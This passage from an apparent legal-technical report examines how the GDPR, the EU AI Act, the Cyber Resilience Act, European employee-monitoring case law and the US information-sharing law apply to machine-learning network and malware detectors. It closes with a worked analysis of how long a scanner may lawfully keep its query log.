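The amendment has not become law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they would instead add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. In September, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported an earlier compromise that would have excluded pseudonymised data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. Such a rule could matter a good deal to the research institute without changing the definition.

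The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and negotiations can start only then. The old definition, as the Court interpreted it in the two judgments, therefore still applies as of December 2026.

### GDPR duties that pull in both directions

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Private companies that monitor their networks usually rely on legitimate interests, under Article 6. Recital 49 recognises network security as a legitimate interest, with preventing unauthorised access and denial-of-service attacks as examples, but covers only what is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital would normally have to rely on a legal obligation or a task in the public interest.

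Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and to test regularly whether their measures work. A hospital that knows attackers can evade its detector and does nothing about it may be in breach. The article doesn't prescribe adversarial training or any other particular technique, though it lists pseudonymisation and encryption among the measures to consider.

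Article 5, however, allows an organisation to collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The organisation may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, and must delete or anonymise them once it no longer needs them for the original one. These limits can conflict with privacy as well as security, because training a detector on more records is one way to reduce what it leaks about each of them.

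Connections to a fertility clinic raise a harder problem, because Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal somebody's health unless a listed exception applies. Neither legitimate interest nor network security is a listed exception. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, a 2023 case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites, the Court of Justice held that information about visits to a website can fall under this prohibition, even if the company is not looking for sensitive information. It is unsettled how far this ruling applies to security logs. A strict reading would affect almost every company that stores complete flow records, since some employee will eventually contact a clinic, a trade union or a church. Member states have backed an exception, with safeguards, for processing sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems, but it is part of the Digital Omnibus and not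 yet law.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. Regulators' guidance from 2017 gives an employer's systematic monitoring of workstations and internet use as an example, so a learned detector on a company network will usually need an assessment. A useful assessment would also cover the detector's defences. For instance, if the engineers plan to use adversarial training, the assessment should include a membership inference test on the resulting model.

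### When a trained detector counts as personal data

Suppose the company deletes its flow records after training and gives the detector to a partner. Whether it has disclosed personal data depends on what somebody could get out of the model. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

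- that somebody could extract the person's data from the model directly, including by statistical inference;
- that somebody could obtain the data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and they expect documentation. The opinion mentions tests against attacks such as membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction. An attack's success rate on a detector is therefore evidence of whether the GDPR applies to the model file. If it does, the company needs a legal basis for giving the model to a partner, and may have to report theft of the file as a data breach. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the file, but it still applies to the training and to the traffic that the detector later analyses.

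The opinion sets no numerical limit, but an average success rate can mislead because the standard protects every individual. In the strictest tests by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, the LiRA attack found very few members, but on average most of the records it flagged were members. An organisation that reported only the attack's overall accuracy would make such a model look safe, even though the likelihood may not be insignificant for the few people the attack flags.

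A membership inference also has to reveal something about a person. The criteria in the EDPB's draft guidelines include whether an inference is specific to one person and could affect that person's rights or interests. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* reports that membership inference alone can be enough to fail this test. Learning that the clinic upload came from one particular company would probably be a meaningful inference about the employee, while learning that the company's training data included an automatic software update would not. This partly answers the objection that membership attacks reveal little about flow records, since a regulator would look at the harmful cases rather than the typical one.

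The draft also proposes a test of whether an inference depends on a person's data. The organisation produces two versions of its output, one with that person's data and one without, and checks whether the inference works only on the first. LiRA and differential privacy rest on the same comparison. But the draft treats everything known to relate to one person as a single record, so a privacy guarantee for each flow would not address the regulators' test. A guarantee covering all of one user's flows would come much closer.

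The same reasoning should apply to federated learning, although the opinion concerns finished models. If a server can reconstruct a hospital's connections from a gradient, it is hard to call the gradient anonymous to the server's operator. Secure aggregation changes the legal position as well as the technical one, provided the server operators are unlikely to combine their shares.

The opinion lists better threat detection as an example of a legitimate interest, so training on personal data is not unlawful in itself under the opinion. However, if a vendor trained a detector unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, regulators expect a customer who buys it to make reasonable enquiries before using it.

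### Whether the AI Act requires detectors to be robust

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to resist attacks on detectors. It requires appropriate measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes (evasion) and attacks on confidentiality (leaks from the model), but only for high-risk AI systems.

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply or critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, which would exclude a detector that only guards a power company's network. Its examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres. Recitals are not binding by themselves, though courts use them to interpret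 the articles. Most intrusion detectors therefore fall outside Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems.

A product that looks for intruders and also shuts down a pump when the pressure becomes dangerous has a second purpose, so it may not meet the recital's "solely" condition. The recital also covers only safety components. The Act separately treats any system intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could come under Article 15, especially if managers use the scores in disciplinary decisions. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

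The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, covers more detectors. It lists intrusion detection systems as important products, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must protect their products against unauthorised access and limit the data the products process. Unlike Article 15, the Act's basic requirements do not mention poisoned training data or evasive inputs. The Act also does not cover a detector that a company builds for its own use.

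### Monitoring employees

European human rights law adds conditions when the people on the network are employees. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in Romania, used a messaging account he had opened for work to write to his brother and fiancée. His employer recorded the messages for several days, confronted him with a 45-page transcript and dismissed him. In Bărbulescu v Romania (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. He knew that the company banned personal use of its computers, but the Romanian courts had not established whether anyone had told him in advance that it might read his messages.

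The Court listed what national courts should examine in such cases:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began;
- how intrusive the monitoring was, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
- what reasons the employer had, and whether a less intrusive method would have served;
- what the employer did with the results, and what safeguards the employee had.

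The Court distinguished between monitoring the flow of communications and reading their content, and required stronger reasons for reading content. Flow records and decrypted payloads differ in much the same way. A company that wants to install an interception proxy would have to explain why metadata was not enough, and the weaknesses of metadata-based detectors could support its case. Its case would be stronger if it exempted medical and banking sites from decryption, told employees how the proxy works and restricted who may read alerts.

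The notice also has to match what the detector does. An employee told that the company "protects its network against attacks" would not expect an analyst to look up her name after a false alarm, or the company to keep her traffic for training. Employees can use the GDPR's right of access to find out whether this happens, but *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Digital Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights.

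### Sharing threat data in the United States

The main US statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA, not to be confused with the federal agency of the same initials). It lets a private organisation monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes and share threat indicators, such as the address of an attacking server, with other companies and the government. The Act also protects the organisation from lawsuits over this monitoring and sharing if it follows the Act's rules.

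Before sharing an indicator, the organisation must remove any information that is not directly related to the threat and that it knows, at the time of sharing, is personal information about a specific individual or identifies one. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by using software. If an attacker emails an employee a malicious attachment, the organisation may share the attacker's address and the attachment because they describe the threat. It should delete the employee's name and address, which usually don't help anyone else recognise the attack.

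This test is narrower than the European one, under which it is enough that somebody could identify her, even if the company does not know that it has. It also applies only to sharing. The Act does not limit how long the company keeps its own logs, though state privacy laws or rules for particular industries may.

The Act fits federated learning poorly. A threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, but a model update combines the influence of attacks and of every harmless connection in the batch, so nobody can read through it and delete the personal parts. A hospital that shares an update might not be able to rely on the Act's protection, although the Act doesn't forbid sharing it.

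The statute first expired in September 2025, and Congress has since revived and extended it only for short periods. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, is holding up a long-term renewal by insisting that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the Act expires, companies will lose its protection from lawsuits, and its duty to remove personal information will also end.

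### Testing a 90-day query log

Suppose a private company in the EU runs a malware scanner that receives 50,000 files a day. It wants to log every query and keep each entry for 90 days to catch attackers who probe the classifier with many versions of one file. Each entry holds the customer's account name and IP address, the time, the submitted file, the features extracted from it and the verdict. The log contains personal data, so the company must show that it has a legitimate interest, that the log is necessary for that interest, and that the interests of the people in the log do not outweigh its own. No court seems to have ruled on a log of this kind, so the following is a reasoned estimate.

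A defender can easily show a legitimate interest in network security, which Recital 49 of the GDPR recognizes. In Breyer, the Court of Justice held that a national law may not rule out keeping visitors' data after a visit unless it allows the website's security to be weighed against their privacy.

Necessity is much harder to show. When Breyer's case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice sent it back to a lower court in 2017 for more facts about the threat, noting that the government did not store such data on some sites that attackers seldom targeted. The scanning company therefore needs evidence about attacks on its own service, most importantly how many queries an attack takes. If one similar file in the log is enough to expose an attacker, the attacker must let each query expire before sending the next, so an attack of n queries takes (n − 1) × R days, where R is the retention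 period in days.

| Log kept for | Files in the log | Time for a 5-query attack | Time for a 100-query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50,000 | 4 days | 99 days |
| 7 days | 350,000 | 28 days | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 1,500,000 | 120 days | 8.1 years |
| 90 days | 4,500,000 | 360 days | 24 years |

If an attack takes 100 queries, a seven-day log already stretches it to almost two years, and the company would find it very hard to justify keeping logs for another 83 days. A five-query attack would be stretched to only four weeks, which gives the company a reasonable argument for keeping logs for 90 days. That argument is plausible because recent attacks on Android detectors succeed within a few queries. But the company would have to show that its scanner can recognise such a short attack from the log, since otherwise the extra storage achieves nothing.

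The necessity test also applies to each field. A scanner that pools all customers' queries compares features, so it does not need the original files or the account names. The company may want names and addresses to block an attacker or report one to the police, but it could keep them in a separate log for a week, then preserve only the entries connected with an alert.

Balancing depends on how the log could affect the people in it and on what they would expect. A customer who submits a file probably expects the company to scan it, but not to keep a list of all their submissions for three months. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, immediate anonymisation and deletion of the original data count in an organisation's favour in this balancing. The next table shows how particular design choices affect the outcome.

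| Design choice | Effect on necessity | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the submitted files | Fails, because the scanner compares only features | A thief gets the full contents |
| Keep account names and addresses for 90 days | Hard to justify if a week is enough to trace attackers | Staff can list everything one customer sent |
| Replace features with salted hashes | Passes, since the scanner can still count shared features | A thief without the salt learns very little |
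| Keep only files that the scanner flags | Easier to justify, with about 450,000 entries if it flags a tenth | Leaves out most ordinary customers |
| Reuse the log to train other products | A new purpose, which needs its own justification | Goes beyond what customers expect |

Some of these choices conflict. Blacklight changes its salt every day, which protects old fingerprints, but a scanner can't compare today's file with last month's because the two have different salts. A 90-day log needs one salt for the whole period, and the company would have to store that salt separately from the log.

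The log as first proposed would probably fail the necessity test, which comes before the balancing test. A log that keeps salted hashes of flagged files for 90 days, and deletes names and addresses after seven days, has a much better chance if the company can show that attackers spread a few queries over months. Without such evidence, the company should keep the hashes for only 7 or 30 days. It should still treat this smaller log as personal data, because the hashes of a file unique to one developer would point to that person.

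The retention period also affects how long the test by Debenedetti and colleagues could work. The test lets one user find out whether another has submitted a file, and hashing does not prevent it. It could work for a week after the original submission if the log is kept for seven days, or three months if the log is kept for 90.
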